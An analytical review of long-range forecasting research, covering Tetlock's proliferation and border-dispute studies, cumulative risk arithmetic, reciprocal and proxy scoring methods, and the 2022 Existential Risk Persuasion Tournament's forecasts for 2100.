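| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with the horizon on both subjects, partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. A forecast of "no change" is nearly always right when only 2% of the changes occur. The base-rate column allows for this. Proliferation experts had about a third of the base-rate forecaster's error at ten years and about half at 25. On borders, both groups had about a third less error than the base-rate forecaster at five and ten years, but only about an eighth less at 25. A single rate of decay, like the one in Karger and colleagues'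 model, would not fit both subjects.

Experts forecast nuclear proliferation better than generalists did. Over 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Experts were also wrong less often when they put the chance above 50%, at 23% of the time compared with 45% for generalists. They had no advantage on questions about borders.

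*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, used a measure that doesn't depend on how common the events are. This measure, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Proliferation experts scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

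Expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border disputes. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that nuclear weapons are a technical subject on which a well-informed newspaper reader will miss important facts, whereas border disputes are easier for outsiders to follow. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose commentary Tetlock and colleagues discuss, thinks experts do best when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. Etel Solingen, another commentator, thinks the generalists assumed that threatened countries would want nuclear weapons and gave too little weight to domestic politics and sanctions. The forecasts partly fit Solingen's explanation. Generalists gave Taiwan a 7% chance of getting nuclear weapons and Saudi Arabia 14%, while experts gave them 1% and 6%. But experts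 gave Iran a higher chance than generalists did, 52% against 46%. All these explanations came after the results, so the real test would be to use them to predict where experts will do well on new subjects.

The evidence that experts can forecast 25 years ahead is also weaker than the scores suggest. Five of the 42 proliferation questions resolved "yes" at 25 years, but they involved only India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea each count twice because the researchers asked about them in both 1988 and 1997. At five years, Pakistan was the only country with a "yes". The statistical comparison of experts and generalists treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, which makes three events look like much more evidence than they are.

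The results also depend on the choice of questions. Adding Iceland and Fiji to the list would have improved everyone's scores, while a list of countries like Iran might have eliminated the experts' advantage. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that any long-range predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." But participants spent only about a minute on each country and might have done better with more time.

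The researchers don't expect their results to settle the argument between sceptics, who think long-range forecasting is futile, and optimists, who think it sometimes works, because neither side has said what evidence would change its mind. They propose that the two sides design a study together and bet on the result in advance. Sceptics might predict that expertise has no effect beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and optimists might predict an effect of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The effect of expertise on proliferation forecasts was 0.4, which would be extremely surprising under the sceptics' prediction but only fairly mildly surprising under the optimists'.

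### Near misses and unmet conditions

A forecaster who said Iran would probably have a nuclear bomb by 2022 was wrong, but perhaps not by much. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if some outcomes had been different, to see how much the results depended on luck.

When the researchers recoded Iran as a nuclear power from 2008, the proliferation experts' advantage over generalists rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. They then supposed that an arms race had led Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya to acquire nuclear weapons too. Everyone's scores became much worse, but the experts' advantage only fell to 0.36. In their later reply, Tetlock and colleagues wrote that the advantage "would vanish fast" if an Iranian bomb set off a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond. Their own test gives that claim little support, although a wider chain reaction might have a larger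 effect. On borders, they supposed that Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had broken away, one at a time, and the experts still had no significant advantage or disadvantage.

Poast has a different objection to grading political forecasts as right or wrong, which is that good theories make conditional predictions. In 1990, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war. A footnote made this conditional on NATO dissolving, and NATO expanded instead, so the prediction looks like a failure only if the condition is ignored. Poast considers the forecast quite accurate. It would be safer to call it untested, since nobody knows what Europe would have been like without NATO.

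Tetlock and colleagues accept the broader criticism. A policy-maker might be interested to hear that Iran has a 30% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, but would find it much more useful to know how lifting or tightening sanctions would change that chance. The researchers call this mismatch a "rigor-relevance gap" and say it has been hard to narrow.

### How risk adds up over time

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, and a peaceful year makes war neither more nor less likely in the next. Avoiding war for a century then means avoiding it 100 times in a row, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The chance of at least one nuclear war is therefore 63.4%. In general, the cumulative risk is

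P = 1 − (1 − f)^T,

where f is the probability in one period and T is the number of periods.

People often add the yearly risks instead, which in this example would make war certain within the century. Others in effect average them and conclude that the risk for the whole century is 1%. A less extreme mistake is to estimate the risk for the first few years and then raise it too little for longer periods.

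Tetlock and colleagues compared each person's 10-year and 25-year forecasts with those the formula implied from their five-year forecast. Under the formula, a five-year forecast of 20% implies 36% for ten years and 67% for 25, while simple addition gives 40% and 100%. Forecasts differed from the formula by 8 percentage points on average and from simple addition by 10, so the formula better described how people thought. Most people who started at 10% or higher still raised their forecasts too slowly as the period lengthened.

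The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat. The numbers below are group averages, and the formula columns start from each group's ten-year figure.

| Years ahead | Experts | Formula | Generalists | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The comparison exaggerates how much more consistent the proliferation experts were than the generalists, because the generalists disagreed widely about the risk over the next ten years. When some members of a group think the risk is high and others think it is near zero, the group's average should rise more slowly as the period gets longer than the formula applied to that average would, even if every member is perfectly consistent.

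Tetlock and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that logically coherent forecasters were also more accurate. They base it on the proliferation experts, who did better on both counts, but in their regression expertise did not significantly predict how closely people followed the formula (p = 0.31). Participants could also answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round very small probabilities down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. A person who believed the five-year risk was 4% would have had to enter 0%, and would then have looked incoherent for entering 20% at 25 years, even though the formula gives 18.5% when the five-year risk is 4%.

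Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Someone who gives Iceland a 50% chance of building a bomb within five years, and therefore a 97% chance within 25, has applied the formula correctly but is absurdly wrong. The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, which may be a poor assumption for a new technology.

### Why most old forecasts are hard to grade

Governments, companies and research institutes have published thousands of other long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser tried to learn from them for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and his main finding was that they are of little help.

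Many old long-range forecasts are too vague to evaluate. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. In 1980, someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers who checked this found two sources that covered other years, so they had to guess the figure for 2000.

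Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good record for someone who was 50% sure of each, but a bad one for someone who was 90% sure. There is usually no simple benchmark either, such as an extrapolation of past trends or a poll of educated people at the time, so nobody can tell whether the predictions were difficult. Many forecasters also had little reason to aim for accuracy, because no one planned to check their predictions.

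A careful study of more than 400 old forecasts, which Mullins completed for Open Philanthropy in 2018, had trouble grading some of them. It treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some strange verdicts. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast as wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. The study also tried to assign dates to predictions that something would not happen, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

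Muehlhauser also doubts how much a grant-maker can learn from even well-designed studies. Tetlock's questions were clearly worded and usually had a base rate to start from, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their own questions quickly, often about things that had never happened. Existential-risk questions differ from Tetlock's in the same way.

### Accuracy by horizon on public forecasting sites

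Two websites for hobbyist forecasters, Metaculus and PredictionBook, offer much larger samples over shorter periods. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* (niplav, 2022) analyses about 45,000 data points from each, with horizons from one day to ten years. The Metaculus data are less informative than the same number of separate forecasts would be, because they are repeated snapshots of the community's combined forecast on a few hundred questions.

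Across all the forecasts, horizon and Brier score were almost uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, so forecasts made further ahead were very slightly better on PredictionBook. When niplav compared whole questions, those open longer received slightly more accurate forecasts on both sites, although the difference on Metaculus could easily have been due to chance.

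Good scores on ten-year questions don't show that people can predict events ten years ahead as well as ten days ahead, because people ask different questions about the two periods. Suppose a site's one-week questions are about games between evenly matched football teams, and its ten-year questions are about whether various small countries will leave the United Nations. Forecasters will get better scores on the ten-year questions because those questions are easier.

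Comparing forecasts on the same question removes this problem. When niplav did this, forecasts became more accurate as resolution approached, as expected. Nuño Sempere, who commented on the analysis, checked the result by subtracting each question's average Brier score from the scores of its individual forecasts. After this adjustment, earlier forecasts did worse on both sites, by a very small amount but too consistently to be chance.

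The improvement this method measures may come mostly from the last few weeks before a question closes, when the answer is often in the news, so it may reveal little about the difference between five years and ten. Resolved questions are also an unrepresentative sample of long-range questions. For example, a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can enter the data in 2022 only if the event happens early.

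niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than guesses. Depending on the method and the shape of the curve, the answer ranged from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years, far longer than the age of the universe. The data evidently can't answer the question.

The Good Judgment Project's results are more orderly but stop at about a year. According to figures that Muehlhauser reproduces, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance at that distance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but nobody knows whether it would. In a more recent test of AI forecasters, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the average time from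 forecast to resolution was 38 days.

### What these records say about unprecedented events

By 1988, several countries had built nuclear weapons and others had started programmes and given them up, so the proliferation experts had precedents to learn from. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a handful of questions might be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts, including whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it feared for its existence, and whether alliances or sanctions could dissuade it. No one could draw up such a list for human extinction, because there are no past cases to base it on.

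Among the events in the 25-year study, from 1997 to 2022, nuclear war comes closest to an existential catastrophe. No country has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945, so the proliferation experts scored better than the generalists, who had thought nuclear war more likely. But any group that thinks an event unlikely will score well as long as it doesn't happen. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts did worse than the generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73.

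We also can't tell from 25 years without a nuclear war how large the danger was. The researchers point out that the true risk might have been 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of avoiding war for 25 years is about 28%, so that outcome is less than four times as likely under the tiny risk as under the 5% risk.

Longer-range forecasts of nuclear war also followed people's general beliefs more closely. Participants who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities of war, and this correlation rose from 0.55 for the next ten years to 0.77 for the next 100. Forecasts for 2097 therefore largely reflected the forecasters' views of deterrence, which short-run results had done little to test.

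Tetlock and colleagues still think that track records deserve some weight, because ignoring them would mean being certain that past skill has no bearing on future accuracy. That is a reasonable argument for listening more to the proliferation experts, but it makes no practical difference here because the experts and the generalists almost agreed on the chance of nuclear war, both by 2047 and by 2097.

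## Scoring long-run forecasts before the outcome is known

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time for the forecaster to learn from it, and a prize payable in 2100 is worth almost nothing today. Reciprocal scoring avoids both problems by comparing the forecast with other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) described and tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*, and most of the 2022 proposals for existential-risk tournaments depend on it.

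### Two teams that predict each other

Organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and randomly divide them into two teams that have no contact with each other. Both teams receive the same question, such as how many people engineered pandemics will kill by 2050. Team members research and debate the question, then each submit a number. That number counts towards their own team's median and also serves as their prediction of the other team's median. Their prize shrinks with the squared distance between their number and the other team's median. They learn their results within days.

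The easiest way to predict what careful people will conclude about pandemics may be to study pandemics carefully. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if every team expects the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on. The prize also doesn't depend on whether humanity survives the century, so forecasters no longer gain by calling extinction impossible, unless they expect the other team to do the same.

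But squared distance penalizes errors in tiny probabilities as lightly as the Brier score does. If the other team's median chance of extinction is 3%, a forecaster who reports 0.38% receives almost no penalty. A logarithmic score that treated the other team's median as the true probability would penalize the 0.38% forecast more heavily than a 70% forecast when the median is 60%.

Reciprocal scoring can also run alongside ordinary scoring. In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed "shadowing", which pairs every question that will stay open for years with a second question about the other team's median forecast. A forecaster might estimate the chance that AI will badly disrupt white-collar work by 2040, and also predict the other team's median estimate. Researchers could score that prediction the next day, without waiting until 2040.

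They expected predictions of the other team's forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthened, because people forecast more carefully when they will soon have to answer for the result. They planned to test this by checking whether such predictions made in 2022 anticipated the ordinary forecasts of 2023 and 2024. They call these scores a "silver standard" and would trust the scores only if they reduced noise or bias, or predicted measurable outcomes.

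The fast feedback shows forecasters how well they understand the other team. It will improve their judgment about pandemics only if that team's views follow the evidence.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

A prize for agreement can reward people for agreeing on any answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't communicate, and they win the prize only if all three give the same answer.

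The game has three simple equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. If all three players give the same answer, whether 0, 100 million or 500 million, anyone who switches alone loses the prize. The organisers can't exclude the lazy answers because they don't know which answer serious work would produce.

Now suppose that Anna always does the serious work, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three will, though not necessarily who. Suppose also that everyone who does the work reaches the same answer, which Karger and colleagues call a common prior. Bob and Charlie then know that someone will say 500 million, so any other answer is sure to lose. As long as the prize is worth the effort, they do the modelling too, and only the high-effort equilibrium is left.

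This argument relies on the all-or-nothing prize. In an actual tournament, forecasters try to match the other team's median, which one diligent forecaster like Anna can't change. If eleven members of a twelve-person team say 100 million and one says 500 million, the median is still 100 million, and a lazy forecaster on the other team who also says 100 million wins the full prize. The lazy equilibrium disappears only if forecasters expect at least about half of the other team to do the work, which is a good reason to recruit people known for doing it.

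The argument also holds if 500 million is the wrong answer. If the standard pandemic models overestimate deaths fivefold, three conscientious forecasters who rely on them will all reach the same wrong number and share the prize.

### The pull of agreement

A second model lets forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Each forecaster's satisfaction is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

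Here f is the person's forecast, θ the true value and f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts. The weight α is how much the person cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for agreement. C(e) is the cost of effort, e. Effort buys better evidence: each person's research gives an estimate scattered around the truth with a variance of 1/e. (The tournaments use the median instead of the average so that a few wild forecasts don't distort the target.)

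The best forecast is a weighted average,

f = α/(α + π) × own best estimate of θ + π/(α + π) × expected average of the others.

A forecaster who has no reason to think that other people's research will point elsewhere expects them to reach the same estimate, and so reports it honestly. But suppose a forecaster believes that 500 million people will die and expects the others to say 100 million. If π is three times α, the best report is 200 million. A larger prize encourages more research, as Karger and colleagues intend, but also increases the pressure to conform.

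Forecasts in the model are honest because it assumes that everyone's evidence is unbiased, that people's errors are independent, and that nobody starts with any information about the answer. Relaxing the last assumption changes the result. Suppose everyone has read the same government report, which is as reliable as each person's own research. An honest forecaster would give the two equal weight. With π still three times α, the equilibrium forecast gives the report 80% of the weight and private research 20%, because everyone knows that the others have read the report too. Forecasters who cared only about the prize would repeat the report.

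*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 methods of this kind, makes the same point with a simpler example. If two people are rewarded for giving a picture the same label, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other person is more likely to write "lynx".

Karger and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2021 and proposed using large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it is safe to use the article. With a team of twelve, that chance rises to 28%. If each person has only a 1% chance of finding it, even a team of 50 will miss it 61% of the time. Whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates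 to move the median.

Karger and colleagues also suggest hiding who is on which team and adding more teams, which would make it harder for friends to coordinate their answers. They suggest discouraging laziness by requiring visible contributions to discussions and holding contests for the best written reasoning. Forecasters may also adjust their answers if they expect the other team to be biased, and Karger and colleagues rely on the superforecasters' record of good calibration to prevent this.

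### A test on four-week forecasts

The main experiment took place in June 2021. Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. Participants answered ten questions about 30 June, less than four weeks away. The questions covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, the oil price, the S&P 500 stock index, temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes. For each quantity, participants gave a central estimate and four other percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

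The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told one group that the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery for the money, in which accuracy didn't matter. Seventeen superforecasters answered the questions separately.

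The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Central estimates | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

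On central estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring (p = 0.40), and both did clearly better than no scoring. The two scored groups also spent similar amounts of time on the survey, with medians of 44 minutes for reciprocal scoring and 41 for ordinary scoring, compared with 37 for the unscored control group.

When all five percentiles were scored together, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.03). This may reflect the measure more than the forecasts. The measure adds up the squared distances from each percentile to the true value, so a forecaster can expect a better score from giving the same central number five times than from reporting an honest range. The typical range from the group scored on outcomes was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

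The experiment is good evidence that people will work for a prize based on other people's forecasts, and that this work makes them more accurate. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring as a tournament would use it, with teams predicting each other's forecasts. Participants instead predicted the forecasts of a panel of better forecasters whose own prizes depended on the actual outcomes, so the scores were still indirectly tied to reality. Lehmann considers the design closer to proxy scoring, which uses a crowd's combined forecast as a stand-in for the truth, and notes that skilled forecasters might respond differently and be better at colluding.

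The instructions also told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Some of the benefit may have come from this advice rather than the scoring rule. That may not matter in practice, as long as forecasters keep believing the advice.

### Estimating the effects of COVID-19 policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited about two dozen people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, formed two teams, and asked each team how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. The teams also estimated how eleven policies and two policy combinations would change the 2020 total if each took effect immediately nationwide.

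The word "immediately" separates a policy's effects from its causes. Governments tend to impose mask mandates when deaths are high, so a forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still expect more deaths in a future with a mandate than in one without. Asking about a mandate that starts today removes that complication. But nobody will ever observe the answer, so ordinary scoring can't handle these questions at any horizon.

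After two weeks, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order. The rank correlation between their central estimates of lives saved in 2020 was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was lower for their optimistic and pessimistic estimates, at 0.60 for the 25th percentile and 0.74 for the 75th. Together, the teams expected a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save more than 40,000 lives in 2020, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save none that year.

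The prize rewards agreement, and both teams read the same epidemiological models and news stories, so the correlation alone is not strong evidence of accuracy. Later research provides a rough check. It supported the teams' forecasts that banning gatherings of more than 50 people and tracing contacts would do relatively little. But the teams considered the stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states adopted.

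In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, though the difference averaged only about 15%. Seven respondents said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked. The precautions evidently kept the temptation to misreport small but did not remove it.

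### Other ways to score without an outcome

Reciprocal scoring is one of a family of methods, most of them older. Proxy scoring drops the second team and compares each person with the crowd. Himmelstein (2021) describes two versions. For a yes-or-no question to which the crowd gives a probability c and a forecaster gives f, they work out as

distance score = 2(f − c)²

expected Brier score = 2c(1 − c) + 2(f − c)².

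The second is the Brier score the forecaster should expect if the crowd's probability is right. Its extra term depends only on the crowd, so both versions give the same ranking of people who answered the same question.

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues tested proxy scoring on data from a geopolitical tournament and found it competitive with ordinary proper scoring when there were few questions. A 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues is more relevant to existential risk because it concerned unlikely events. Lehmann reports that proxy scoring made these forecasts significantly more accurate than no incentive did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. The researchers could measure accuracy only because they could check the outcomes.

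In 2023, Atanasov and colleagues also combined the two kinds of score, judging forecasts on resolved questions against the outcomes and forecasts on open questions against the crowd's. In data from two old tournaments, the combined score identified skilled forecasters better than past results alone, mainly when few questions had resolved. But Lehmann points out that the crowd-based proxy scores predicted accuracy very well in one tournament and barely at all in the other, and the paper doesn't explain why.

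Surrogate scoring rules, which Liu, Wang and Chen presented in 2020, treat other people's answers as a noisy reading of the truth and correct for the noise. Suppose the crowd's verdict is right 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. If the crowd says "yes", the forecaster gets

(0.8 × score if yes − 0.2 × score if no) / 0.6,

and the terms swap places if the crowd says "no". On average, this equals the score that the forecaster would have received from the true outcome. The difficulty is knowing the 80%. Researchers can estimate it from patterns of agreement over many questions if people's errors are independent, but a mistake that everyone shares looks just like accuracy.

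In the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. They are rewarded for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If everyone expects 20% to say "yes" and 30% do, each "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and each "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it do. A sincere answer should therefore tend to be more common than the group predicted.

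Prelec's method needs a fairly large group, a short list of possible answers and people with the same prior beliefs. Most studies of it have simply told participants that honesty would earn them the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This works quite well, but it would work with any scoring formula. One application to long-term energy prices produced strange scores. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, would have earned high scores, while those who predicted a rise of 26% to 50% would have earned negative ones.

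Choice-matching connects a long-run question to a short-run one. Lehmann's example asks what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100, and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Forecasters receive a score for their own answer about 2030, plus a share of the average score of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. If a sceptic pretended to be an optimist about 2100, part of their score would depend on the optimists' 2030 forecasts, which the sceptic expects to be wrong. The method fails if people disagree about how the two questions are related. A study in Warsaw paired support for solar panels with donations to reforestation, and only 54% of participants thought the two went together, while as many as 25% thought the opposite.

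In a self-resolving prediction market, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) describe the design in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. Everyone except the last few then receives a payment for how much they improved on the previous forecast, with the final forecast treated as the true probability. Someone who moves the estimate from 10% to 20% when it ends at 25% earns

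0.25 × ln(0.20/0.10) + 0.75 × ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ 0.085.

The last few receive a flat fee because too little information arrives after them to judge them by.

This partly solves the lynx problem. A forecaster with private information reveals it by moving the estimate, and later forecasters take it into account, so that information can reach the final forecast. If nobody has anything to add and the estimate never moves, nobody earns anything. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent given the true answer, which rules out shared mistakes.

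Experiments on simpler markets of this kind are hard to interpret. In one, people estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and a self-resolving market did as well as an ordinary one. But so many participants failed a comprehension check that Lehmann suspects they didn't notice the difference between the two markets.

Logical-consistency checks don't require other forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction caused by AI a 5% chance and extinction from any cause a 4% chance. A trader could sell the forecaster a $1 bet on the first for 5 cents and buy one on the second for 4 cents, for a sure profit of at least one cent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such checks in 2023 for AI systems whose answers people can't verify, and found that GPT-4 predicted sporting records would get worse over time. Paleka and colleagues later scored language models by how much a trader could make from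 their contradictions, and found that more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores. These checks can catch careless forecasters quickly and with little effort, but they can't identify accurate ones, because someone who gives every catastrophe a zero chance is perfectly consistent.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Karger and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that convergence between teams "is no guarantee of truth" and may reflect shared misconceptions. They think this problem is worse for estimates of what a policy would achieve than for explanations that help people forecast, because actual outcomes can eventually expose a bad explanation.

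In the COVID-19 tournament that used reciprocal scoring, the teams agreed closely about policies, but the forecasters badly underestimated the pandemic. Their combined median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 American deaths, and they gave only a 5% chance to more than 300,000. By 29 September 2021, the country had reported almost 317,000 deaths for the year. A forecaster who had foreseen this in August 2020 would have earned less under reciprocal scoring than one who shared the common view.

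Disagreement between groups causes a related problem. In the XPT, which also asked participants to predict others' forecasts, superforecasters and AI experts gave very different probabilities of extinction caused by AI. If organisers use superforecasters as the target, an expert who believes 3% will earn the most by reporting the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. If they use the experts, superforecasters will earn the most by reporting the experts' median. Reciprocal scoring can't show which group is right, because it treats the median of whichever group the organisers chose as the correct answer. Mixed teams would avoid that choice, but then the median would depend on how many superforecasters and experts the organisers recruited.

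Karger and colleagues say it is critical that forecasters not know the other team's prior views, since otherwise they can guess its median without studying the question. Publishing results makes this harder to ensure, because anyone who enters a later tournament on AI risk can look up what superforecasters said in the last one.

People can also learn through practice to exploit rewards for agreement. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, participants repeatedly played a simple game that paid them according to how their reports compared with other players'. They soon settled on dishonest reports that paid better, while people on a fixed wage were more truthful. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and reporting honestly took no effort, so the fixed wage had an advantage it would lose in difficult forecasting. Still, a tournament that keeps the same teams for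 years would give them plenty of practice.

Karger and colleagues propose to keep checking the method against questions that do resolve. If forecasters who predict other teams' forecasts well also predict next year's indicators accurately, we can reasonably give some weight to their views on 2050. This check would help detect a general lack of skill, but not a mistake that affects only forecasts about the distant future. For example, two teams could forecast every AI benchmark correctly for five years and still share a wrong belief about whether AI systems will remain under human control.

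The idea that reciprocal scoring slows the decline in accuracy is also still a hypothesis, and the 2022 model's longer useful horizon for reciprocal scoring depends on it. The 2021 experiment can't support it, because all its questions had the same horizon of less than four weeks, and reciprocal scoring did no better than ordinary scoring even at that horizon. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters to the two methods, ask both groups about one, five and ten years ahead, and see whether the reciprocal group's advantage grew with the horizon.

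## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the XPT put several of that year's proposals into practice. Its organisers paid people for accurate short-run forecasts, for predicting one another's long-run forecasts, and for explanations that their teammates found useful. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) states that the organisers also hope to learn over the coming decades whether the people who forecast best for 2024 will forecast best for 2030 and 2050. So far they have results only for the questions that resolved by mid-2025.

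### How the tournament worked

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts, most of whom specialised in AI, biological risks, nuclear war or climate change. In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, one of the organisers, says that about 500 people applied and that research assistants decided who counted as an expert. He calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists take existential risk unusually seriously, so this probably widened the gap between the groups' forecasts. Two other effects may have narrowed it. Three superforecasters declined to join because they considered the risks too small to be worth their time, and some of the most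 worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to forecast them.

The tournament had four stages. First, participants forecast alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, where they discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each one included both groups. Finally, participants read other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own forecasts once more. Participants wrote more than five million words of discussion on an online platform.

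Everyone had to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could choose to answer the rest. Clancy (2023) counts 59 questions in total in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. The institute counts 172, presumably because many questions had several deadlines.

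The incentives depended on the forecast horizon. For questions about 2024 and 2030, the organisers set aside grant money for accuracy bonuses, calculated with a proper scoring rule. For later dates, participants gave their own forecasts with no payment for accuracy, then competed to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

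Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that most of the prize money rewarded things other than predicting extinction, including forecasts of smaller disasters that might precede it. This removed the financial reason to report a zero probability of extinction. It also meant that no money depended on the tournament's best-known numbers, people's own forecasts for 2100.

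### The forecasts for 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. These are the median forecasts at the end of the tournament:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
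| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

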